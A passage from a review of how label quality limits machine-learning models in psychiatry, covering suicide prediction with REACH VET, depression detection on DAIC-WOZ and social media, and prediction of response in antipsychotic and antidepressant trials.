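A model trained on these diagnoses would reproduce the gap, whatever its cause. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 Black patients and 20 of 1,000 White patients have schizophrenia. Clinicians recognise 18 of the 20 in each group, but they also wrongly diagnose 30 Black patients and 2 White patients. Black patients then have 48 diagnoses and White patients have 20, a ratio of 2.4. A model that reproduced every diagnosis would score 100% in both groups and pass a check for equal accuracy by race. Yet 30 of the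 48 Black patients it flagged would not have schizophrenia, compared with 2 of the 20 White patients.

Those labels are equally consistent with the opposite. If 48 of the Black patients really were ill, the same model would be right about all of them, and a developer who "corrected" it would make it miss people who need treatment. Removing race from the inputs does not show which possibility is true. It also may not remove the gap, because a patient's neighbourhood, insurance and choice of clinic can act as stand-ins for race.

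### Suicide: an outcome that someone can check

A death is much easier to verify than a diagnosis, so suicide seems a better target for a model that uses health records. The best-known programme that uses such a model is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run since 2017. An average of 17.7 veterans a day die by suicide, according to the VA report that Kime (2026) covers in *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year*.

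Each month, software estimates every VA patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. Coordinators receive the names of the 0.1% of patients at highest risk in each VA facility, and clinicians review those patients' care and contact them. The original model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability. It used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, medicines and emergency visits.

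The VA uses death certificates to identify who died by suicide, and its other sources would make poor labels. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that VA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among their patients. Screening patients is not enough either, since 72% of suicides occurred among people who had screened negative on the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm.

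Even with good labels, suicide is very hard to predict because it is rare. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month there were about 6.28 million patients, of whom 179 died by suicide in the following 30 days. The model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide. It did pick out people at higher risk, since their suicide rate was 19 times that of everyone else. But only 0.054% of the flagged patients died by suicide, and the model had not flagged 98.1% of the patients who did.

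Some of this is because suicide is rare. Even if all 179 deaths had been among the 6,276 flagged patients, only 2.9% of those patients would have died by suicide. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because flagging nobody would be 99.997% accurate.

The results look better if the target includes suicide attempts. With that target, Harris and colleagues counted 2,236 events a month, and 5.2% of the flagged patients had one. But attempts get into the data through diagnosis codes and staff reports, so this target has the same weaknesses as other record codes. The model's inputs also include previous attempts. Patients who told a clinician about one attempt are probably more likely to report the next, which would make the model look better at predicting attempts than it is.

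Because suicide is rare, it is also hard to tell whether the programme saves lives. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared flagged patients with patients just below the threshold and with similar groups from before the programme began. They found that REACH VET was associated with a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, but they found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to 24 months and again found no effect on deaths. Their 24-month estimate was compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

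A model that predicts a verifiable outcome can still work less well for some patients than for others. About 93% of the patients in the 2021 evaluation were men, so a risk factor that matters mainly to women adds little to the model's overall performance. The original model left out military sexual trauma, which one in three female veterans and one in 50 male veterans report to their VA clinician, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). A VA official told reporters for The Fuller Project's *Veteran Suicide Prevention Algorithm Favors White Men* that this trauma was not among the most powerful predictors. It may still be one for women, even if it is not for VA patients as a whole. Version 2.0, in use since June 2025, includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and leaves out race and ethnicity.

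Neither version covers veterans without a VA record. Nearly half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither VA health care nor VA benefits, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025).

Death certificates can be wrong about suicide, because a coroner or medical examiner has to judge whether the person meant to die. In *How many people die by suicide each year?*, Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of underreporting and estimated that official figures miss 17.9% of suicides worldwide and 11.5% in high-income countries. One study in their review found that the national death index had missed about 5.5% of suicides within a week of discharge from a VA psychiatric ward.

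Overdoses are the hardest deaths to classify. In Maryland, medical examiners recorded 5,059 suicides and 11,592 deaths of undetermined manner between 2012 and 2020. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial suicide risk prediction in the State of Maryland*, found that the suicides clustered in large, mostly rural areas, while the undetermined deaths clustered in and around cities and were more common in deprived areas with little access to care. They argue that leaving so many deaths undetermined leads to an undercount of suicides in minority groups. Similarly, an American study of young people in Meda's review found that, all else being equal, examiners were 40% more likely to classify an ambiguous death as undetermined if the person was Black rather than White.

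An examiner who suspects that an overdose was a suicide looks for a note or a psychiatric history, the two kinds of evidence that *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths* studies. A psychiatric history usually means a diagnosis in a health record. So if two veterans die of similar overdoses, the one with a recorded diagnosis of depression is more likely to be ruled a suicide than the one whose depression no clinician noticed. If the deaths are ruled that way, a model that predicts suicide from psychiatric diagnoses would be scored as correct for flagging the first veteran, and missing the second would not count as an error.

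## Speech and text labelled by questionnaires, self-declaration or annotators

Depression can change how people speak and what they talk about, so many researchers try to detect it from recordings or written text. They can rarely afford a diagnostic interview for every speaker or writer, so most take their labels from a questionnaire, from people's own statements that they have depression, or from annotators who read and judge the text. Unlike a diagnosis code in a medical record, a questionnaire can at least identify people whose depression no clinician has noticed.

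### DAIC-WOZ and its labels

Much of this research uses DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 recorded interviews in English. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, report that the participants were American veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. They talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. A person in another room controlled her, hence "WOZ" for Wizard of Oz, and chose from 191 fixed prompts, from questions about sleep to "uh huh". Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, cite a review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from this collection or one derived from it.

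Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so totals run from 0 to 24. At the usual cut-off of 10, 57 participants (30%) are labelled depressed. These labels come from screening scores, not clinical diagnoses, as *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out. The cut-off also discards information, since participants who scored 9 and 10 get opposite labels while those who scored 10 and 24 get the same one.

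Some labels are wrong. One DAIC-WOZ label contradicts the participant's PHQ-8 score. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) corrected several such errors in E-DAIC, an extended collection of 275 interviews.

### Learning from the interviewer's questions

Several teams reported better results when their models used Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the models could infer the labels from Ellie's prompts. They trained one model on the participants' words alone and another on Ellie's prompts alone, then tested both on 35 other interviews.

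Burdisso and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the depressed group, it combines the share of flagged people who have the label with the share of labelled people whom the model flags. They averaged this with the equivalent score for the other group. The model that read only participants scored 0.85, and the model that read only Ellie scored 0.88. When they counted people as depressed only if both models flagged them, the score rose to 0.90, the highest anyone had reported for text from these interviews.

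With 12 depressed people among the 35, those three scores correspond to five, four and three errors. The ranking therefore means little, but a model given none of the participants' words should not have scored close to the others.

The model given only Ellie's prompts relied on a short stretch in the second half of the interview, about the participant's mental health history. When a participant said yes to "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?", so the model only had to detect those questions. Burdisso and colleagues checked this with a second type of model, which scored 0.84 on the second half of Ellie's prompts but 0.60 on the first half.

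A past diagnosis is evidence that someone may be depressed now, so a model that relies on it is often right. But such a model mostly finds people whom a clinician has already diagnosed. It would be least useful for people who have never been diagnosed, who are the main reason for screening.

Using clinicians' diagnoses as labels does not stop models from classifying participants by the interviewer's words. Watawana and colleagues tested this on ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with participants whom clinicians had diagnosed using DSM-5 criteria. One of their models scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On the 47 interviews of the official DAIC-WOZ test set, however, the interviewer's words lost their clear advantage. The two models that read only the virtual interviewer, Ellie, scored 0.53 and 0.62, against 0.68 and 0.59 for those that read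 only participants. The earlier DAIC-WOZ scores were inflated because Watawana and colleagues had chosen each model's best settings on the same 35 development interviews.

Other comparisons between models on these data are just as unreliable. Ishikawa and Duke trained 96 versions of a depression model on E-DAIC and ranked them by cross-validation and again on the official test set of 56 people. The version that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test set, and the best on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. Their own best model had an F1 score of 0.72 when they held out one participant at a time.

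### How well a PHQ score matches an interview

Errors in the PHQ labels affect the score of any model, with or without shortcuts. The meta-analysis that *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* draws on compared the PHQ-9 with semi-structured interviews, mostly the SCID. At a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.85. Suppose 1,000 people fill it in and an interviewer would diagnose 100 of them, or 10%:

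| | Interviewer diagnoses depression | Interviewer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 people with high scores would get the diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 39%. A researcher who used the questionnaire to estimate the prevalence of depression would get 22%, more than double the true 10%. Levis and colleagues found the same tendency when they pooled data on 9,242 people from 44 studies. *Longitudinal survey of depressive symptoms among university students during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that a cut-off of 10 substantially overestimated prevalence.

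The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the labelling errors in DAIC-WOZ. If the pooled figures hold there, about 22 of the 57 participants labelled depressed would not get the diagnosis in an interview, and about 6 of the other 132 would. A model that matched the interview diagnosis for every participant would be about 85% accurate against the dataset's labels. The estimate is rough because DAIC-WOZ used a slightly different questionnaire, the PHQ-8, and its participants were not typical of those in the meta-analysis.

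The cut-off of 10 is a compromise. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports scores for 44,503 people from 100 studies, 10% of whom had major depression. The median score was 13 for people with depression and 3 for the rest, but at least a quarter of those with depression scored 9 or less. The cut-off that worked best in a single study could be anything from 3 to 18.

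The choice of reference interview also matters. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer can ask extra questions and use clinical judgement, while in a fully structured one, a lay interviewer reads a script word for word. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe scripted interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid. The PHQ-9's sensitivity is only 0.67 to 0.75 against scripted interviews, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*. The scripted interviews may therefore have wrongly diagnosed some of the people the questionnaire appears to miss.

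Two methods can also find similar rates of depression while disagreeing about who is depressed. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared the PHQ-9 with a scripted interview in the same 4,483 German adults. It scored the PHQ-9 with a diagnostic algorithm, which looks for a pattern of symptoms, instead of using the total score. The algorithm found depression in 2.7% of people and the interview in 3.9%, but only 54.5% of the algorithm's cases were also cases in the interview, and kappa was 0.43.

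A high PHQ score may not be specific to depression. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, reports a correlation of 0.84 between PHQ-8 scores and the severity of PTSD symptoms in DAIC-WOZ. It is therefore unclear whether a model trained on such labels has learned to detect depression, PTSD or distress in general.

Text models have a further advantage because the text and the label both come from the participant. A participant who tells Ellie, the virtual interviewer, about sleepless nights will probably report them on the PHQ-8 too. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages full of symptoms with passages that mentioned few. Their text models' scores rose sharply on the symptom-rich passages, while scores from models that used only the sound of the voice barely changed. A text model may therefore do well mainly by finding where the participant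 mentions symptoms covered by the questionnaire.

### The same interviews, rated 880 ways

Developers can now skip training and ask a general-purpose language model to rate an interview. Lin did this with 11 open models, varying the wording of the request, whether the model saw Ellie's side of the interview, the answer format and how the answers were turned into a score. The combinations made 880 "raters", and each rated all 189 interviews.

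Most of the raters ranked people reasonably well, with a median AUC of 0.75 against the PHQ-8 labels. But pairs of raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 classified an average of 40% of the participants differently as depressed or not depressed. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and these raters used very different cutoffs. In Lin's example, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of them with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, classifying 78 people correctly. Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one of the 30, classifying 48 people correctly.

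Some raters answered with letters, where A stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day". When Lin reversed the letters, the share of participants flagged changed by 21 percentage points in the typical model.

Lin then used the labels of 40 participants to reset each rater's cutoff, so that it labelled about as many people depressed as the PHQ-8 did. Average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters halved. The adjustment is useful and needs few labels, but a program that called everybody "not depressed" would be right about 70% of the time. The adjustment also makes the rater depend on the PHQ-8, so if the questionnaire labels too many people as depressed, the adjusted rater will too.

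### Forum members and self-declared diagnoses

Social media offers far more text than any set of interviews, but few users have filled in a PHQ. Researchers often label users as depressed because they belong to a forum such as Reddit's r/Depression or have written something like "I have depression". Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, advise against relying on these proxies. They note that even when people are asked directly whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression, their answers agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

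Ernala and colleagues (2019) trained models on Twitter data with three common proxy labels of this kind, then tested them on patients with clinically confirmed diagnoses. The models did well on new data with the same kind of label but poorly on the patients, which Shani and Stade cite as evidence of poor external validity.

A model can match its proxy labels perfectly and still miss most depressed people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are depressed, and a study labels the 100 members of a depression forum as depressed. Only 70 of them are, while the others have recovered or joined to help a relative. A model that recognises forum members perfectly scores 100% against these labels but finds only 70 of the 1,000 depressed users. If it has learned to spot people who discuss depression online, it may do no better on patients who never mention it.

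Shani and Stade accept that clinical interviews are too expensive for many projects. They suggest checking a proxy against an established clinical measure in a subsample, or combining several proxies.

Questionnaires avoid the problem of who chooses to declare a diagnosis, but they have critics too. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) discuss a well-known study in which paid online workers completed a depression questionnaire and shared their Instagram photos. A model then linked the colours of the photos to the questionnaire results. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this way of producing labels "ground truth manufacturing". They argue that a questionnaire can only support a diagnosis, which a clinician reaches by combining several kinds of evidence, and that photo colours have no clear conceptual connection to depression.

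Their argument is strongest against the claim that such a model can diagnose depression. The correlation with photo colours may still be real, and a weak signal could have some use in screening. But a developer would have to compare the model's results with interviews to show that it is useful, because agreement with the questionnaire doesn't establish how many of the flagged people are depressed.

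### Keeping only the clear cases

Annotators can label any post, even if its writer has never mentioned a diagnosis. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, started with 40,191 tweets that annotators had rated for depression, along with a measure of the annotators' confidence. They kept 1,566 tweets labelled depressed and a random 1,566 labelled non-depressed, all with a confidence above 0.95. They also dropped the severity ratings to reduce disagreement further.

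Suppose annotators are sure about 400 of 1,000 posts, and a model is right about 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 74% on all the posts, but 95% if the developer discards the ambiguous ones. Discarding ambiguous posts from the training data can be sensible, since their labels are often wrong. But discarding them from the test data removes the cases on which the model most needs testing, and clinics have to assess ambiguous cases too.

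Clear cases are often clear because they contain a word such as "depressed" or "depression". Among the tweets that Shao and colleagues kept, 73% of the depressed group contained such a word, against 22% of the others. A rule based only on those words would therefore be right about 76% of the time. The five language models they tested had F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.87. The models tended to classify tweets with such a word as depressed and to miss depression in the rest.

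The label also describes the tweet, not its writer. Shao's team had psychology professionals and trained students mark which PHQ-9 symptoms each tweet expressed. Low mood appeared in 92% of the depressed tweets, but no other symptom appeared in more than 27%. The average tweet expressed about 1.6 of the nine symptoms, while a diagnosis requires five. The annotators saw only the text given to the model, so a high score shows that the model labels tweets as they do.

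In *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health*, Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to mark passages in social media posts that expressed PHQ-9 symptoms. They showed its answers to three clinicians and used the ones the clinicians agreed with as the ground truth. The clinicians agreed well with one another (kappa 0.74), but the published set contains only 40 posts. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, matched its labels with 93% and 94% accuracy.

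GPT-4o would score 100% on this test, because the clinicians' selection removed its mistakes. The selection also inflates the scores of similar models. If GPT-4o gets 70 of 100 posts right, and a similar model gets 66 of those 70 right but only 6 of the other 30, the similar model's true accuracy is 72%, but it scores 94% on the 70 posts that remain after selection. The clinicians also saw GPT-4o's answers before giving their own opinions, which left them open to incorporation bias. If they had annotated the posts before seeing any model's output, the test would have kept the posts that GPT-4o got wrong.

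### Psychiatrists who use the questionnaire

Involving psychiatrists does not always change what the label measures. *MF-GCN* (Rahman, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a "gold standard" dataset of 103 people, whose patients came from a psychiatric hospital in Dhaka. One psychiatrist screened participants in conversation, and two others then set the final score, mainly with the PHQ-9. They could explain questions that patients had misunderstood, but the result was still a PHQ-9 score, with most of the weaknesses described above.

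The camera filmed participants' faces while they answered the PHQ-9, so the inputs and the label came from the same few minutes. Rahman and colleagues collected data at the hospital and at the University of Dhaka. If they recorded most patients at one site and most controls at the other, a model could also learn to recognise the room or the microphone.

The model had a sensitivity of 0.96 and an F2 score of 0.94. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 75 of the 103 participants scored 5 or more on the PHQ-9. If those 75 made up the depressed group, labelling everyone depressed would give a sensitivity of 1 and an F2 score of 0.93. In a harder task with three levels of severity, the model had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.87, so it had learned something from the data.

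### When psychiatrists side with the model

In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 3,699 people in South Korea to describe one happy and one painful memory. They trained language models on the transcripts to predict each person's PHQ-9 score. The finished model assigns a probability to every score from 0 to 27, adds up the probabilities above and below a cut-off, and uses the difference between the two sums as its measure of confidence.

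The main result, an AUC of 0.789, is for a cut-off of 5, which marks only mild symptoms. That cut-off classed 38% of participants as depressed, but at least a quarter of people without major depression in the large PHQ-9 database scored 6 or more. With a cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.835. The same method reached 0.880 on DAIC-WOZ at that cut-off, probably because people talk about their symptoms more openly in clinical interviews.

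Moon and colleagues also discarded uncertain cases. The model's accuracy was 72.8% on all 740 test participants and 92.9% on the 11.5% for whom its confidence was highest, where the AUC was 0.904. Unlike Shao and colleagues, they selected cases by the model's own confidence, which a clinic would also have for a new patient. A clinic could act on the confident predictions, but it would have to refer nearly nine in ten patients to a clinician.

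Two psychiatrists then reviewed 16 cases in which the model was highly confident but contradicted the PHQ-9 label. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. Two of the 12 participants had scored 5 and 6, so a cut-off of 10 would have removed those apparent errors without any review. The other ten had low scores, but the psychiatrists thought they were depressed. They suggested that some of these participants were not fully aware of their mood, or felt their distress mainly as physical symptoms. One participant seemed resigned and asked, "Isn't everyone like this?"

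The psychiatrists' judgements are evidence that some PHQ-9 labels are wrong, but weaker evidence than an independent diagnosis would be. Both psychiatrists were co-authors, and they judged whether the model's answer was appropriate without first giving their own. They read a transcript of a painful memory that the researchers had asked for and did not interview the patient. In one case they accepted the model's answer although a comment noted that distressing words are expected from someone describing a son who has died.

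The review could also only raise the model's measured accuracy, because the psychiatrists looked at cases that had counted as errors. If a participant hides low mood both on the questionnaire and in the recording, the PHQ-9 score is low, the model predicts a low score, and the case counts as correct, so nobody reviews it. To estimate the model's real accuracy, Moon and colleagues would have needed psychiatrists to interview a random sample of participants, including many for whom the model and the questionnaire agreed.

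## Treatment response as the target: antipsychotic and antidepressant trials

A diagnosis of depression is a poor guide to which treatment will work. Doctors choose antidepressants mainly by trial and error, and only 42% to 53% of patients respond, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers would therefore train models to predict response to treatment instead of diagnosis. Such a model could be useful even if psychiatrists never agreed on what schizophrenia is. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clozapine, the only effective drug for psychosis that has resisted other treatment. If a model could identify patients unlikely to respond to ordinary antipsychotics, a clinician could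 offer them clozapine sooner.

Researchers measure response with a symptom scale, however, and they have to decide how much improvement counts.

### How one point changes the label

In antidepressant trials, response usually means a fall of at least 50% on the Hamilton scale, whose standard version has 17 items and a maximum score of 52. A man who scores 25 before treatment and 12 eight weeks later is a responder, because his score has fallen by 52%. If he scores 13 instead, the fall is 48% and he is a non-responder, though the one-point difference could reflect a slightly better night's sleep. Another man who goes from 16 to 8 is a responder after improving by 8 points, while the first man would be a non-responder after improving by 12, from 25 to 13.

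Researchers mostly measure schizophrenia symptoms with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. Someone with no symptoms scores 30, so researchers should subtract 30 before calculating a percentage. A patient who goes from 90 to 75 has improved by 15 out of 60 points, or 25%, which is a common cut-off for response. A final score of 76 would be a 23% improvement, just below that cut-off. Without subtracting 30, the first patient's improvement would come out as 17%, and the researcher would wrongly count them as a non-responder.

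Many schizophrenia studies instead use remission, which requires a score of 3 (mild) or less on each of eight core symptoms. The full definition requires this for six months, but short trials drop that condition. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) applied three definitions of a good outcome to the same 1,513 patients after four weeks of treatment. Symptom scores had fallen by at least 25% in 54% of patients and by at least 50% in only 20%, while 34% were in remission. Some patients in remission had not improved by 25%, including at least 11 of the 182 teenagers, of whom 58 were in remission but only 47 had improved by that much.

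### What a Hamilton total leaves out

A single total treats all points as interchangeable. Three Hamilton items on insomnia are worth up to 6 points together, and the items on appetite and weight loss are worth up to 4 more. Suppose a woman scores the maximum on all five items and 20 overall. Her doctor prescribes mirtazapine, an antidepressant that makes many people sleepy and hungry. If her sleep, appetite and weight return to normal, her score halves to 10 and she counts as a responder, even if she feels as sad, guilty and suicidal as before. A model trained on that label might learn to predict who will sleep better on a sedating drug.

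Bagby and colleagues reviewed the scale in 2004 and concluded that raters generally agree on the total score but agree poorly on some individual items. They also found that the items measure more than one thing, and that how the items group together varies from sample to sample.

Even when raters agree well on total scores, many response labels remain uncertain. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 7 points and a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in one rating is about 2.2 points (7 × √0.10). An error of that size hardly matters for a patient whose score falls from 25 to 5, but if the final score is close to half the starting score, a second rater could easily give the opposite label.

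### The outcome nobody sees

Even a perfect measurement of improvement would not measure the drug's effect. Suppose a woman's Hamilton score falls from 24 to 12 during eight weeks on an antidepressant. Her depression might have lifted by 4 points without treatment. Another 3 points might be regression to the mean, if she joined the trial in an unusually bad week and her score then returned to its usual level. Trials make this more likely by admitting only people who score above some minimum. Expecting to get better and seeing a sympathetic clinician every fortnight might account for 2 points, and a lenient rater for 1. The drug's own effect would then be 2 points out of 12. Nobody can observe this breakdown, because she cannot also go through the same eight weeks without the drug.

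A placebo group shows how large the influences other than the drug are on average. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) combined 18 placebo-controlled trials of the antipsychotics risperidone and paliperidone. Among patients who still had ratings at about four weeks, 36.4% of those on a drug and 31.1% of those on placebo were in remission. More patients had dropped out of the placebo group, which probably makes the drugs look weaker than they are. If all dropouts count as not in remission, the figures are 26% and 19%. Either way, most of the patients in remission on a drug would probably have reached remission on placebo.

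A model trained on response labels can be accurate without distinguishing patients the drug helped from those who would have recovered anyway. Of 100 patients who take the same drug, for example, 30 might recover with or without it, 15 only because of it, and 55 not at all. The label "responder" applies to 45 of them. A model that identifies exactly those 45 is 100% accurate, but the drug made no difference for 30 of them. A doctor needs a model that identifies the 15 patients the drug helped, but that model would be only 70% accurate against these labels.

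Choosing between two drugs is harder still, because each patient's outcome on the other drug is missing. He and colleagues found that most models predict the outcome of a single treatment and do not compare alternatives. Some researchers estimate the missing outcome from similar patients who took the other drug. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* uses such methods, and acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the resulting model without the missing data.

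Researchers can at least check whether a model predicts improvement in people who did not get the drug. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* describes a model that used brain scans to predict who would improve on ketamine. Its balanced accuracy was 60.0% in outside groups treated with ketamine and 41.1%, no better than chance, in patients who received saline instead. This difference would be expected if the model had detected something specific to ketamine, but a model this weak could also fail in the saline group for other reasons, such as a small sample or a different scanner.

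### Five antipsychotic trials

Chekroud and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts response in one trial also works in another. They used five trials from the Yale Open Data Access project, an archive of clinical trial data. Each trial compared an antipsychotic with placebo in people with a DSM-IV diagnosis of schizophrenia and used the PANSS. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and one each enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers.

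The models had 217 inputs, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history, blood and urine tests, and the treatment each patient received. The main method for predicting remission at four weeks was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, often to zero.

| How the researchers tested the model | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
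|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients it had trained on | 72% | 66% to 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 56% to 67% | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48% to 61% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50% to 58% | 2 of 5 |

Random forests and other definitions of response gave the same pattern. The University of Cologne's *Clinical predictive models created by AI are accurate but study-specific* reported that the models predicted response very accurately within a trial, but that is true only of the first row, where the models were tested on the same patients they were trained on. The fairer figure for a single trial is 60%, and even that is probably a little high, because the researchers tried 400 settings and reported the cross-validated accuracy of the best one.

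Pooling four trials gave the models more patients and more variety, yet accuracy on the fifth trial was no higher. Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The patients may differ too much between trials, since the diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. But the models also did poorly when they moved between the most similar trials.
- The trials may not have collected the right information, or enough of it. Data on patients' social circumstances were missing, for example.
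- Outcomes may depend on details of a trial, such as how it recruited patients. These are the same for everyone in the trial, so a model trained there cannot learn their effect.

The researchers add that the drugs may act too far downstream of whatever causes schizophrenia, or of the symptoms that the scale records. Poor labels are therefore one possible cause, but the study was not designed to isolate their effect. The researchers changed how they divided PANSS scores into good and bad outcomes, but every definition relied on the same ratings. Each time they tested a model on a new trial, the patients, hospitals, raters and protocol all changed at once.

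Random rating errors would have lowered accuracy within a trial about as much as between trials, so they cannot easily explain the drop from 60% to 54%. Differences in how raters scored patients from one trial to the next could explain it, as could several other differences between the trials. To measure the effect of the labels, researchers would need to train and test the same model on two sets of ratings of the same patients, one more reliable than the other.

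### A rebuttal from the same archive

Hieronymus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the models failed because they had too many useless inputs. With 217 inputs and about 1,000 to 1,400 training patients, some inputs will match the outcome by chance, and a model that relies on them will do worse on new patients.

To test this, they kept only 33 inputs: the 30 PANSS items at the start of treatment, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. They mixed patients from all 18 trials so that differences between trials could not affect the result, and used training groups the same size as Chekroud's. The elastic net's average balanced accuracy was 58%, and it fell to 54% when they added 184 columns of random numbers. Random forests fell from 61% to 53% with 104 random columns added.

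Useless inputs alone can produce a result like Chekroud's, but they may not fully explain it, because Chekroud's five elastic-net results also fell within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues would expect without the random columns. The 33 inputs also had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for doing well in earlier analyses.

When trained on 4,384 patients, a combination of five models reached 63%, and it reached 68% on three further trials not used in training. Coutts and colleagues also found that models could transfer between trials. A model trained on a trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia predicted remission in a trial of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis with a balanced accuracy of 63.5%. Training on the first-episode trial and testing on the other gave 65.7%.

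These studies show that better-than-chance prediction is possible across trials, but not that the models predict the effect of a drug. A patient whose core symptoms are nearly mild at the start needs little improvement to reach remission, so the starting scores alone should predict remission to some degree. Coutts and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Their models predicted the severity of patients' symptoms after three months fairly well, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.58 in the trial they had not been trained on. They predicted the percentage change in symptoms much less well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.14, which explain only 2% to 4% of the variation.

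Most studies of prediction models in psychiatry do not validate their models externally. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which only 20.0% and 29.9% of studies did so.

### Trials in which a model helped choose the treatment

A randomised trial can avoid the missing-outcome problem. Researchers randomly assign some patients to treatment guided by a model and the rest to usual care, then compare the two groups' outcomes. The results so far are mixed.

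The PReDicT trial enrolled 913 patients with depression in five European countries, most of them in primary care (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021, *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*). Patients judged the emotions in photographs of faces before they started an antidepressant and again a week later, because antidepressants seem to make people read faces more positively within days. A model used the changes in their answers and symptoms to predict whether they would respond to the drug. If it predicted no response, the clinician received advice to adjust the treatment.

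After eight weeks, 55.9% of patients whose antidepressant treatment was guided by a predictive algorithm had responded, compared with 51.8% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Response meant a 50% fall in the score on a questionnaire that patients filled in. On a scale scored by clinicians, the response rates were 57.6% and 58.4%. Guided patients had slightly less anxiety at eight weeks and functioned better at 24 weeks, but the difference in functioning had faded by 48 weeks. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* found almost identical gains in health-related quality of life in the two groups.

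The model was unlikely to help patients because it was only 57.5% accurate and clinicians changed the medication of only 65% of the patients it flagged. They usually raised the dose, and higher doses of common antidepressants may not work better.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reported a clearer benefit in English talking-therapy services. In stepped care, the usual system, most patients start with guided self-help and move to full psychotherapy only if they need it. In the trial, a model estimated each patient's chance of recovery and recommended that those with poor prospects go straight to psychotherapy. Of the patients who were depressed at the start, 52.3% recovered with the model's help and 45.1% with stepped care. Recovery meant a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9, to a score below 10.

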